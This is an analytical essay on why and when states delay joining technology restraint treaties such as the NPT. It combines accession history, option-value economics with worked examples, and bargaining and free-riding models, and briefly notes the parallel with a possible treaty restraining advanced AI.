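# The value of delaying accession to technology restraint treaties

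## What does it mean to delay joining a technology restraint treaty?

In a technology restraint treaty, states agree to give up or limit the development, testing or possession of a strategic technology. The most widely joined is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force on 5 March 1970 and now has 191 parties. Others from the same period include the 1963 Moscow treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and a 1971 convention that bars nuclear weapons from the seabed.

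A state delays joining a technology restraint treaty when it could join but does not. Ireland signed and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on the day it opened. Japan signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1976, France joined in 1992, and India has never joined. A state that delays keeps its freedom of action and gains time to see how the treaty works, but it may lose trade, nuclear fuel, aid or standing. Governments would face the same choice over an agreement to restrain the most capable AI systems. The NPT probably provides the fullest record of that choice, since states have joined it early, joined it late or stayed out over more than half a century.

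### How a state becomes bound

A state can join a treaty in two steps, by signing and then ratifying, or in one, by acceding. A state that signs announces that it intends to join. It becomes bound when it ratifies, usually after a vote at home, and deposits the ratification document with a depositary, a government that keeps the treaty's records. (The NPT has three depositaries: Britain, the United States and Russia, which took over the role from the Soviet Union.) A state that did not sign while the treaty was open for signature accedes instead, and becomes bound when it deposits its accession document.

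Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets the timetable for joining. States could sign until the treaty entered into force, which required ratification by the three depositaries and forty other signatories. Since then, any state may accede at any time, and the treaty binds it from the day it deposits its instrument of accession. An Australian government list, *Signatories to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1971), names 97 governments that signed before the treaty entered into force.

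A government that did not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before signature closed lost no legal right, since accession has no deadline. Signing was mainly a political signal, and some governments deliberately kept it weak. Indonesia signed on 2 March 1970, three days before signature closed, and declared that this was in no way a decision to ratify. It ratified in July 1979. The US government's register of deposits in Washington, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which runs to May 2003, reproduces this declaration and many like it.

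Delay in joining a treaty such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can take three forms. A government can sign and then ratify late, as Japan, West Germany and Italy did. It can let the signature period pass and accede years later, as South Africa, China, France, Argentina and Brazil did. Or it can stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel have. Until a government accedes, its formal status doesn't show whether it will join late or never. France and India were both outside the treaty for 22 years before France joined.

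Some states join a treaty late without having delayed. Lithuania joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined in 1994, because they had only recently become independent. Any count of states that delayed has to exclude such cases.

### What the NPT asks and offers

The NPT divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, the five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states build them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to acquire them. When Japan signed in 1970, its government called this division discrimination and said the nuclear-weapon states should end it by eliminating their arsenals.

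Under Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 can join as nuclear-weapon states, so the effect of delay depends on when a state first tested. France and China had both tested before the cut-off and joined as nuclear-weapon states in 1992, so waiting did not affect their status. India first tested in 1974. It can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal, and waiting longer does not improve its position. The date is hard to change because an amendment under Article VIII needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

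Article III imposes the heaviest practical duty. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection and accounting that cover all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities rather than a single reactor or shipment. A late joiner must open negotiations with the IAEA no later than the day it deposits its instrument of accession, and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. The article also affects states outside the treaty to some extent, because parties may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards cover the material involved.

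In return, Article IV affirms the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and know-how. This is the treaty's main incentive to join, and states outside it have no claim to this benefit. Under Article VI, every party also pledges to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. The pledge has no deadline or inspection, so non-nuclear-weapon states accept definite, immediate limits in exchange for a vague promise about the future. Much of the argument about delay starts from this imbalance.

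Joining a treaty later can mean accepting a longer commitment. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It also provided that, after 25 years, the parties would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A government that ratified in the 1970s therefore took on a commitment that would come up for renewal in 1995, while Brazil, which acceded in 1998, took on one with no end date. Argentina acceded three months before the 1995 decision, in time to have a vote on it.

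Only North Korea has tried to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It acceded in December 1985 and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, claiming that it owed no new notice because an earlier, suspended withdrawal had already used up the three-month notice period. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the IAEA's board responded on 12 February 2003 by declaring the country in further non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council. Withdrawal is quick on paper, but it does not rebuild a programme that a state has dismantled or erase what inspectors have learned. Accession therefore comes closest to an irreversible commitment for states that have such a programme to give up.

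### Who joined, and when

The dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* and match those in the American register, except for China's.

| State | Signed | Became bound | Step | Years after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | Ratification | 5.2 |
| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | Ratification | 5.2 |
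| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | Ratification | 6.3 |
| South Africa | Did not sign | 10 July 1991 | Accession | 21.3 |
| China | Did not sign | 9 March 1992 (other sources: 11 or 17 March) | Accession | 22.0 |
| France | Did not sign | 3 August 1992 | Accession | 22.4 |
| Argentina | Did not sign | 10 February 1995 | Accession | 24.9 |
| Brazil | Did not sign | 18 September 1998 | Accession | 28.5 |
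| India | Did not sign | Not a party | None | – |
| Pakistan | Did not sign | Not a party | None | – |
| Israel | Did not sign | Not a party | None | – |

Sources give three dates for China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) gives 9 March, as does the Dutch database. *L'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes nucléaires* (Cabanel, 1992), a report to the French Senate written a few weeks after the accession, gives 11 March. The American register gives 17 March. The most likely explanation is that a government may deposit its papers in three capitals on different days, and the American register covers only Washington. Similarly, Italy deposited its papers in Washington on 2 May 1975, while the UK Parliament's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons [Moscow Version]*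 gives 4 May for Moscow.

The depositary records for France and Argentina are more reliable than some of the handbooks. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 2 August 1992 for France and 17 February 1995 for Argentina. But 2 August was a Sunday, and the State Department described a ceremony in Washington on Monday the 3rd. The UN treaty series entry, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993), also lists 3 August, provided that the London deposit was the effective one. These discrepancies matter little compared with delays of two decades.

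The three states in the table that signed but ratified late did so five to seven years after signing. The five that acceded took more than twenty years, and all five did so in the 1990s, within about seven years of one another.

### Where the treaty stands in 2026

The parties to the NPT review it about every five years. The most recent review conference, the eleventh, met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states took part, and that disputes among a handful of governments, including Iran and the United States, prevented agreement on an eight-page draft. *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (Arms Control Association, 2026) attributes the final breakdown to references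 to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on. It also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for the lack of new steps on disarmament.

The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without agreement, and the last final document dates from 2010. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes the draft as a very modest text that would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and for the decisions of earlier conferences.

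A government still outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can learn little from a failed review conference about what most members want, because a final document needs consensus and a single objector can block it. Every legal duty under the treaty also survives the failure. *Three Strikes* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, accepts both points but still finds a structural strain, because confidence erodes when non-nuclear-weapon states come to see the bargain as one-sided. That seems right, and the damage falls mostly on the disarmament half of the bargain, set out in Article VI. Membership has held, and as of mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed no renunciation by any party, including North Korea. The only UN members outside the treaty are India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

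### Four reasons to wait

A government may delay joining a treaty because it expects to learn who else will join, how intrusive the inspectors will be or whether the treaty will last. When Switzerland signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, it declared that it would not send the treaty to parliament until it judged that enough other states had joined. Membership had grown from 46 to 91 by 1975, according to Carl Robichaud, a nuclear-policy grantmaker writing in Asterisk, and Switzerland ratified in March 1977. Waiting to learn more is worthwhile only if the new information could change the government's decision.

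A government may also delay joining to keep a weapons programme that membership would end. Robichaud names Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as states with active programmes that declined to join at the start. Such a government is holding an option if it is undecided about the bomb and keeps its laboratories running as a hedge, but if it has already decided to build the bomb, it isn't delaying, however long it stays outside.

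A third motive is bargaining. A government that would join on better terms stays out, or signs without ratifying, to gain leverage. When West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it stated in writing that it would not ratify until the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had agreed on how inspections would work. Showing that bargaining worked would require evidence that the terms improved and that they did so because of the delay.

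The last motive for delay is domestic politics. A cabinet may favour a treaty but lack the votes, face resistance from a ministry, party or industry, or have more urgent bills to pass. Even a willing government takes time. President Mitterrand announced on 3 June 1991 that France would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France deposited its instrument fourteen months later. Colombia signed on the opening day in 1968 and ratified in April 1986. Trinidad and Tobago signed the same summer and ratified in October 1986. Robichaud lists neither as having a weapons programme, and it is hard to see what option either was keeping open by waiting.

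A government can have several of these motives at once, and the reasons it gives in public are weak evidence of which one dominates. A state with a secret programme has a strong incentive to cite unfair inspections or slow disarmament instead. Whether a government moves toward joining once its stated condition is met is better evidence. Early gestures, such as votes, are a poor guide. In the General Assembly vote on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 (published by the IAEA that year), France, India, Argentina and Brazil abstained. South Africa voted in favour, then stayed outside the treaty for 23 years, during which it built and dismantled six nuclear warheads.

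## When is waiting worth more than joining now?

A government may conclude that joining a technology restraint treaty is worth more to it than the weapons programme it would have to give up. Economists have argued since the 1970s that joining at once is often still a mistake. The government may do better to stay outside for a while if it expects to learn something important and could not easily undo its decision.

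The argument is relevant to two of the motives for delay, waiting to learn and keeping a programme. The economists who developed it wrote mostly about forests, canals and factories, so it needs some adapting to apply to treaties. It also covers only the gain to the state that delays. A state that keeps a bomb programme for ten more years may gain while its neighbours lose.

### Where the idea comes from

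Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental cost can reduce its net benefit, which justifies some restriction of the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Using averages ignores the fact that the planner can still build the road later but can't restore the old forest once the road is built.

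Other economists applied the idea to business investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argued that investors should commit only when deferring a project would cost more than the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a formula for how far a project's benefit must exceed its cost to justify investing. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this work to a wide audience in their textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), which counts the loss of the option to wait as part of the cost of an investment.

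*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD cost-benefit manual, lists three conditions for a gain from delay: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn by waiting. A state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can easily meet the first, since it may not know whether a rival will build a bomb, whether an ally's protection will last or whether its own engineers will succeed.

Irreversibility varies much more between states, since joining is easy to undo for a state that had no programme and hard for a state that has dismantled one. This matters because, as McDonald and Siegel point out, waiting would have no value if an investor were certain to recover the cost.

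Waiting to learn more about a treaty helps a government only if it can get the information while it remains outside, and soon enough to use it. Governments often take this for granted. The OECD notes that a government gains nothing by delay if nothing will resolve its uncertainty. Some facts, such as how much inspections will hurt a country's own industry, may become clear only after it joins.

### A worked example

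Suppose a state has a small weapons programme. Joining the treaty would bring it benefits worth 60 units but would end the programme. The programme has a 0.4 chance of proving worth 100, perhaps because a neighbour arms, and a 0.6 chance of proving worth only 10. The state will learn which value is right one period from now, and a gain received then is worth 0.9 times the same gain today.

The programme is worth 46 on average, so joining now yields 60 − 46 = 14, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours joining. If the state waits, it joins only if the programme proves to be worth 10, and gains 50. If the programme proves to be worth 100, the state stays out and neither gains nor loses. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 50 = 27, which is 13 more than joining now.

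| Choice | Programme proves worth 100 (chance 0.4) | Programme proves worth 10 (chance 0.6) | Expected value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join now | −40 | 50 | 14 |
| Wait one period, then decide | Stay out: 0 | Join: 50, counted as 45 | 27 |
| Never join | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 13 is the gain from learning first minus the loss from joining later. Learning first lets the state avoid a 0.4 chance of losing 40, which is worth 16 next period and 14.4 today. The state loses a tenth of the 14, or 1.4, by joining a period later. In Bernanke's terms, the information is worth more than the cost of deferring, so the state should wait.

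Information has this value only if it could change the decision. Suppose instead that the programme will prove worth either 40 (chance 0.4) or 50 (chance 0.6). The average is still 46 and joining now still yields 14, but the state would join in both cases. Waiting would only delay the 14 by one period, which reduces its value to 12.6, a loss of 1.4. A government can therefore be quite unsure what its programme is worth and still have no reason to delay.

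Waiting can be worth more than joining now even when the programme is unlikely to prove valuable. With the original values of 100 and 10, waiting is better whenever the chance of 100 exceeds about 11%. Joining now has a positive expected gain until that chance reaches about 56%, so between these two figures a government that compares only joining now with never joining will join too early. Above 56%, it would reject the treaty, but it should still keep open the possibility of joining later.

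### Quasi-option value and real option value

Economists use two measures of the gain from waiting, with similar names. Traeger (2014) explains how they relate in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning for a decision-maker who has already decided to wait. Real option value, from Dixit and Pindyck, is how much better a decision-maker does when able to wait than when limited to choosing between now and never.

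In the example, a state that waits and learns expects 27. If it waits but ignores what it learns, it joins next period regardless and expects 12.6. The quasi-option value is the difference, 14.4. If the state had to choose between joining now and never joining, it would join now and expect 14, so the real option value is 27 − 14 = 13.

The two measures can lead to different decisions, even though the gap between them looks trivial here. Suppose the answer takes so long to arrive that a gain made then is worth only 0.4 of the same gain today. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 6.4, because a state that waits is better off with the information than without it. But waiting is worth only 12 in total, less than the 14 from joining now, so the real option value is zero and the state should join. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify delay.

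Traeger's working paper *What's the Option?* (2013) gives a correct decision rule for each measure. With real option value, waiting is better if the value is positive, and otherwise the ordinary test of whether joining is worthwhile applies. With quasi-option value, the decision-maker must add the simple option value (12.6 here), which is the value of being able to act later without new information, and compare the total with the gain from acting now. Traeger considers real option value the more direct guide to a decision, and quasi-option value and simple option value together more useful for showing where the gain from waiting comes from.

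The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Fisher argued in 2000 that quasi-option value and real option value were equivalent, and Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they were not. The OECD chapter cites Traeger on the difference, but then defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate choices. On that definition the example gives 13, which is Traeger's real option value. A government deciding whether to join should also use 13 as the value of waiting, since it needs to know how much better it does by waiting than by joining.

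### What delay costs, and what a way out is worth

So far, the state has lost only time by staying outside. If delay also causes other losses worth more than 13 in today's value, waiting is worth less than 14 and the state should join now.

Small yearly losses add up over a long wait. Suppose interest runs at 4% a year and the state needs ten years to learn what its programme is worth. Before counting yearly losses, waiting is worth only about 6 more than joining now. A loss of 1 a year over those ten years comes to about 8 in present value, so the state should join now. If learning the programme's worth took twenty years, joining now would be slightly better even without any yearly loss. Waiting for a single piece of news is therefore a poor explanation for a delay of two decades, unless the programme could prove far more valuable than in this example or the losses from staying outside were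 close to zero.

A benefit does more to speed up a state's decision if the state would lose it by waiting. In the example, the other members could persuade the state to join now by raising the benefit of membership from 60 to just over 88, or by offering a bonus of just over 13 only if it joins now. The first increase has to be larger because the state could also collect it by joining later. The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation gives states less reason to hurry, since Article IV extends it to all parties whenever they join. A state may also wait in the hope of a better offer from members, but that is bargaining rather than learning.

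Uncertainty about the programme makes waiting more attractive, but a right to leave makes it less so, because the state can join first and learn afterwards. Suppose the state joins now, learns that its programme is worth 100 and leaves, at a cost that covers rebuilding, sanctions and lost trust. If leaving otherwise puts it back where it would have been, joining now is worth 30 minus 0.4 times the cost. That exceeds the 27 from waiting if leaving costs less than 7.5 in today's value.

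This condition is hard to meet, since a state whose programme is worth 100 would have to be able to restore it for less than 7.5, penalties included. If it has dismantled its plants and its scientists have found other work, it probably can't. A state that keeps a large civilian nuclear industry under Article IV may find it easier to return to weapons work. A treaty with a fixed term lets every member leave on a known date.

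If the state loses 5 by staying outside for the period, it should join now as long as it would lose less than 20 by leaving, instead of 7.5. A treaty that imposes large losses on states that leave can therefore still attract early members if the losses from staying outside are large enough.

### How large should the margin be?

In the example, one piece of news arrives on one date. In reality, the benefit of membership and the value of a programme change constantly, and a government can reconsider every year. McDonald and Siegel modelled this kind of decision. In their basic case, the cost of acting is fixed, while the benefit moves randomly from moment to moment around an expected trend. For a treaty, the cost is the value of the programme and the benefit is what membership brings.

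The best rule in this model is to wait until the benefit reaches a fixed multiple of what the state gives up. The multiple is β/(β − 1), where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the yearly interest rate, and σ is the volatility, the typical size of the random yearly change in the benefit, as a percentage. The payout rate, δ, is the share of the benefit that a member receives each year and a state outside the treaty forgoes. In the model, it represents the loss from delay.

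With an interest rate and a payout rate of 4% each and a volatility of 20%, r − δ is zero and 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2. This makes β equal to ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the multiple is 2/(2 − 1) = 2. The state should therefore join only when membership is worth at least twice what the state gives up. McDonald and Siegel (1986) also report that a multiple of two is optimal for reasonable parameter values.

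The multiple changes a lot with the inputs. The table keeps the interest rate at 4%.

| Payout rate | Volatility | β | Benefit needed, as a multiple of what the state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 2% | 20% | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.4 |

A state waits to join until the treaty's benefit reaches some multiple of its programme's worth. More volatility raises that multiple, and a larger loss from delay lowers it. If the yearly loss from staying outside doubles from 4% to 8%, a state that would have waited for a benefit of twice its programme's worth will join at 1.4 times. This large response suggests that members can do more to get others to join by increasing the losses from staying outside than by arguing that the treaty is worth joining.

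The option to join later can be worth a good deal even when joining now would bring no gain. McDonald and Siegel calculate the value of an option to invest when the benefit exactly equals the cost. With 2% interest, a volatility of about 14% and no expected growth in the benefit, the option is worth 25 cents for every dollar the investment costs. If the benefit shrinks by 5% a year on average, the option is still worth 6.3 cents.

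For many states, the value of the programme changes more than the benefit of membership. McDonald and Siegel's model covers this case too, since it also applies to a firm deciding when to scrap a project. The treaty benefit corresponds to the scrap value. With the same 4% rates and 20% volatility, the state should give up its programme once the programme's value falls to half the treaty benefit, again a ratio of two.

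If the value of a treaty and the value of the bomb a state would give up by joining both change over time, the best time to join still depends on their ratio, since doubling both should double the value of the option to join without changing when to use it. The value of waiting therefore depends on how volatile the ratio is. A regional crisis may make a bomb more valuable and also make a treaty that binds the neighbours more valuable. If the two values rise and fall roughly in proportion, the ratio hardly moves and the state has little reason to wait, however turbulent the region is.

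### Where the model fits a government badly

The basic model assumes that the option to join lasts forever on the same terms. This fits the NPT better than it fits most investments, because accession has no deadline. But terms can change, as the NPT's did in 1995, and another treaty might close to newcomers. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of losing the option has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With the 4% rates and 20% volatility above, a 5% yearly chance that the treaty closes lowers the required multiple from 2 to about 1.6.

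A known deadline also reduces the value of waiting. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal, 2018) models an investor who learns about the size of an oil reserve and must commit to the field by a fixed date. The value of waiting to learn is high at the start and shrinks as the date approaches, because less time remains for learning. The reserve's size is fixed, so the investor's estimates also settle over time. Similarly, a government that wants to know how IAEA inspectors behave should be able to answer most of its questions by watching them for a few years. A rivalry with a neighbour keeps changing, so it can justify a longer wait.

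Staying outside a treaty can have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where a government that delays avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse. Similarly, a state that keeps its programme may provoke a rival into starting one, and may be unable to stop the rival by joining later. Suppose that in the example, delaying by one period creates a one-in-five chance of this, which joining now would prevent, and that the state would lose 100 if the rival built an arsenal. The expected loss is 18 in today's value, so waiting is worth 9 instead of 27 and the state should join now.

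More uncertainty can also favour acting sooner. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, modelled a government that chooses when to make a single costly cut in emissions. The damage from pollution fluctuates, and the government learns only by watching whether the underlying trend is up or down. Larger fluctuations lead it to act later, as in the standard theory, but a wider gap between the two possible trends leads it to act earlier on average, probably because very different trends are easier to tell apart. By analogy, a government unsure whether a rivalry is heading for war or settlement may find out fairly soon, while one facing constant minor crises may never feel sure.

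The prospect of learning does not favour caution as generally as the early papers suggested. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, reports that economists have since found opposing effects, and that Epstein worked out a condition in 1980 for telling which is stronger. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a Resources for the Future paper, argues that the early result holds more widely than most economists think. It still fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices such as accession, and less reliable for partial steps such as pausing tests or opening one reactor to inspectors.

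The hardest problem is probably measurement. A firm considering an oil field can look up the price of oil and estimate its volatility. Nobody trades nuclear weapons programmes, so there are no market prices from which to estimate a programme's value or volatility. The 20% volatility above is only an illustration. McDonald and Siegel (1986) also assume that the option belongs to well-diversified investors, whereas a state has one programme and one security situation. In their earlier paper, they warn that risk aversion can reverse the effect of volatility on when to invest.

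Estimates of the value of waiting in other fields are mixed. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right. It also describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, which found that the cost of committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. The sample is small, and the two results are too far apart to suggest a typical figure.

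Governments may not calculate the value of waiting at all. Livermore's 2013 law review article *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* examined how the US Department of the Interior leased offshore oil fields. The department ran detailed cost-benefit analyses and auctions, but it treated each decision as now or never and left out the value of delay. If officials omit that value for a commodity with a daily price, foreign ministries seem unlikely to have calculated it for a bomb programme. A government could still act as though it had, by joining soon after its programme loses value or after the disadvantages of staying outside grow. Such timing would be better evidence for the theory than any document that mentions options.

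Politicians also have shorter horizons than the model assumes. A cabinet that gives up a weapons programme faces angry generals and scientists immediately, while most of the benefits come under later governments. It may delay for that reason even if it has nothing left to learn and joining is clearly good for the country.

Finally, the model has a single decision-maker, but the information a state waits for may depend on what other states do. If every government waited until enough others had joined, as Switzerland did, none would join and none would learn anything. The NPT avoided this problem, probably because many states had no programme and little to gain from delay. Ireland and others like it joined early, so more hesitant governments could learn by watching them.

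## Can a state get better terms by holding out?

The calculations above took the treaty's terms as fixed. But a state outside a treaty may hope that members will improve the terms to bring it in, while members hope it will give up and join anyway. Each side's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. Some states also have a reason to stay out whatever the terms, because they may enjoy much of what a treaty achieves without giving anything up.

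### Bargaining first, enforcing later

In the 1980s and 1990s, many political scientists argued that states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future, because a state that cheats today loses the other side's cooperation for years. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but argued that states must first agree on what to enforce. Almost any treaty can be written in many ways, and caring more about the future makes it harder for states to agree on one version.

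In his model, two states choose between two deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. A deal gives the two states combined benefits of 1 a year, and each state loses a fixed amount for every year without a deal. Both hold out until one concedes, which economists call a war of attrition. Once a deal is in place, either state can cheat for a while before the other notices, after which both stop cooperating for good.

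Fearon works backwards from the second stage. A state will keep a deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the yearly rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is how long it can cheat undetected, a is what it gains per year by cheating, c is what it loses per year without cooperation, and z is its yearly benefit under the deal. A patient state has a low r, so it keeps the deal even when detection is slow. A state with a small z is the most tempted to cheat.

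If the states expect cheating to ruin either deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously. If both deals would hold, they are competing for the difference between the better and the worse one, every year into the future. When they don't settle at once, the average wait is

T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are the first state's yearly benefits under the two deals, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without one. The wait grows as r falls. A patient state puts a higher value on decades of better terms, and loses less by getting them a year late.

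Fearon gives an example in which x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. With a discount rate of 10%, the average wait is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. The table shows the results of his formulas at other discount rates, assuming that a state could gain 20 a year by cheating.

| Discount rate | Longest undetected cheating at which both deals still hold | Average wait for a deal | Chance of a deal within a year |
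|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 86% |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 11.2 years | 5 years | 18% |

The wait also depends on how much each state loses without a deal and how close the two deals are. If each state lost only 1 a year instead of 5, the average wait at a 10% discount rate would be five years instead of one. The wait would be about ten weeks if the losses stayed at 5 but the two deals were close, with x at 0.6 and y at 0.4.

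These are the longest waits the model allows. In other solutions, one side may concede at the start. In a second version, where neither state knows how much the other loses from delay, waiting also signals that a state loses relatively little. Suppose each state's yearly loss is between 1 and 2, and the discount rate is 10%. A state that loses 2 concedes immediately, one that loses 1.5 holds out for up to four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for up to 17. The state that loses less from having no deal tends to get the terms it wants.

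The assumption that only two deals are possible matters a lot, because real negotiators can split the difference. Fearon reports that in models with free compromise and full information, the parties usually settle at once. Long standoffs can still occur if each side is unsure of the other's limits, but it is theoretically unclear whether patience makes them longer.

Fearon's evidence from arms control fits the model fairly well. Washington and Moscow spent six years discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests and got stuck on inspections inside the Soviet Union. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban, which each could verify from outside the other's territory. Once satellites made it possible to count missiles, the talks that led to the 1972 arms limitation agreements stalled mainly over the numbers and types of weapons. Fearon admits that he cannot measure how patient governments are, so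 he compares agreements by how long governments expected them to last, which is a rough substitute. He also notes that complexity, scientific disputes and domestic politics delay agreements.

States also settle faster in this model if the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. By that logic, governments had less reason to fight over the NPT's terms in 1968 than over those of a permanent treaty, because they expected to reconsider its duration after 25 years.

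### Free riding

In Fearon's model, two states cannot cooperate without each other, but a treaty open to nearly 200 states can take effect without most of them. A state may do best if the others join and it does not, which economists call free riding. They have studied it mostly in environmental treaties, but the incentive exists with weapons too. India would be safer if Pakistan gave up its nuclear weapons, whether or not India joined the NPT.

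*Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) uses a simple model in which every country either pollutes or stops, and the members of a treaty choose together what is best for them as a group. Suppose there are 20 identical countries. A country gains 1 by polluting, and its pollution lowers every country's payoff, including its own, by 0.15. If all 20 stopped, each would be better off by 2 than if all polluted.

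Only seven countries will join. With seven members, each gives up 1 and gains 7 × 0.15 = 1.05 from the members' restraint. If one left, the other six would each gain only 0.9 for the 1 they give up, so they would start polluting again and the country that left would be worse off. With eight members, however, any one could leave, pollute, and still benefit from the restraint of the remaining seven. The seven members each end up with a net gain of 0.05, while the 13 outsiders each gain 1.05 without giving anything up.

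Fewer countries join the treaty when the problem is worse. If each country's pollution did 0.3 units of harm to every country, four members would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, and a fifth country would do better by staying out. If the harm were only 0.06 units, restraint would take 17 members to be worthwhile, and 17 countries would join.

### Joining before or after the facts are known

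Governments often say that they need to know more before they join. Kolstad and Ulph cite opposing views on whether knowing more helps states agree. Oran Young argued in 1994 that states agree more easily while they are still unsure who will win and lose, and Richard Cooper argued in 1989 that they agree only once they have resolved most of the uncertainty.

Suppose the damage in the model is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.3. The table compares governments that decide whether to join and whether to pollute without knowing the damage, governments that learn it before deciding whether to join, and governments that join first and learn it before deciding whether to pollute. The joint gain is the total for all 20 countries, compared with no treaty.

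| When governments learn the damage | Expected members | Expected joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| After all decisions | 6 | 15.6 |
| Before joining | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| After joining, before deciding whether to pollute | 4 | 10 |

Learning first therefore brings in more members but produces a worse result, because seventeen countries join when the damage is slight and their restraint achieves little, while only four join when it is severe. This is Kolstad and Ulph's general finding. Information can't hurt a state acting alone, because it can always ignore what it learns, but here a state can't stop the others from acting on the information.

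Other models give different results. In a three-country model by Na and Shin, which Kolstad and Ulph describe, all three countries join if they decide before learning who will gain most, but at most two join if they decide afterwards. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extends that model to any number of countries and finds that the timing makes no significant difference. Ulph's *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning* (2004) finds that learning usually does no harm to membership or welfare if countries commit permanently. If they can join or leave each period, learning raises later membership but lowers total welfare.

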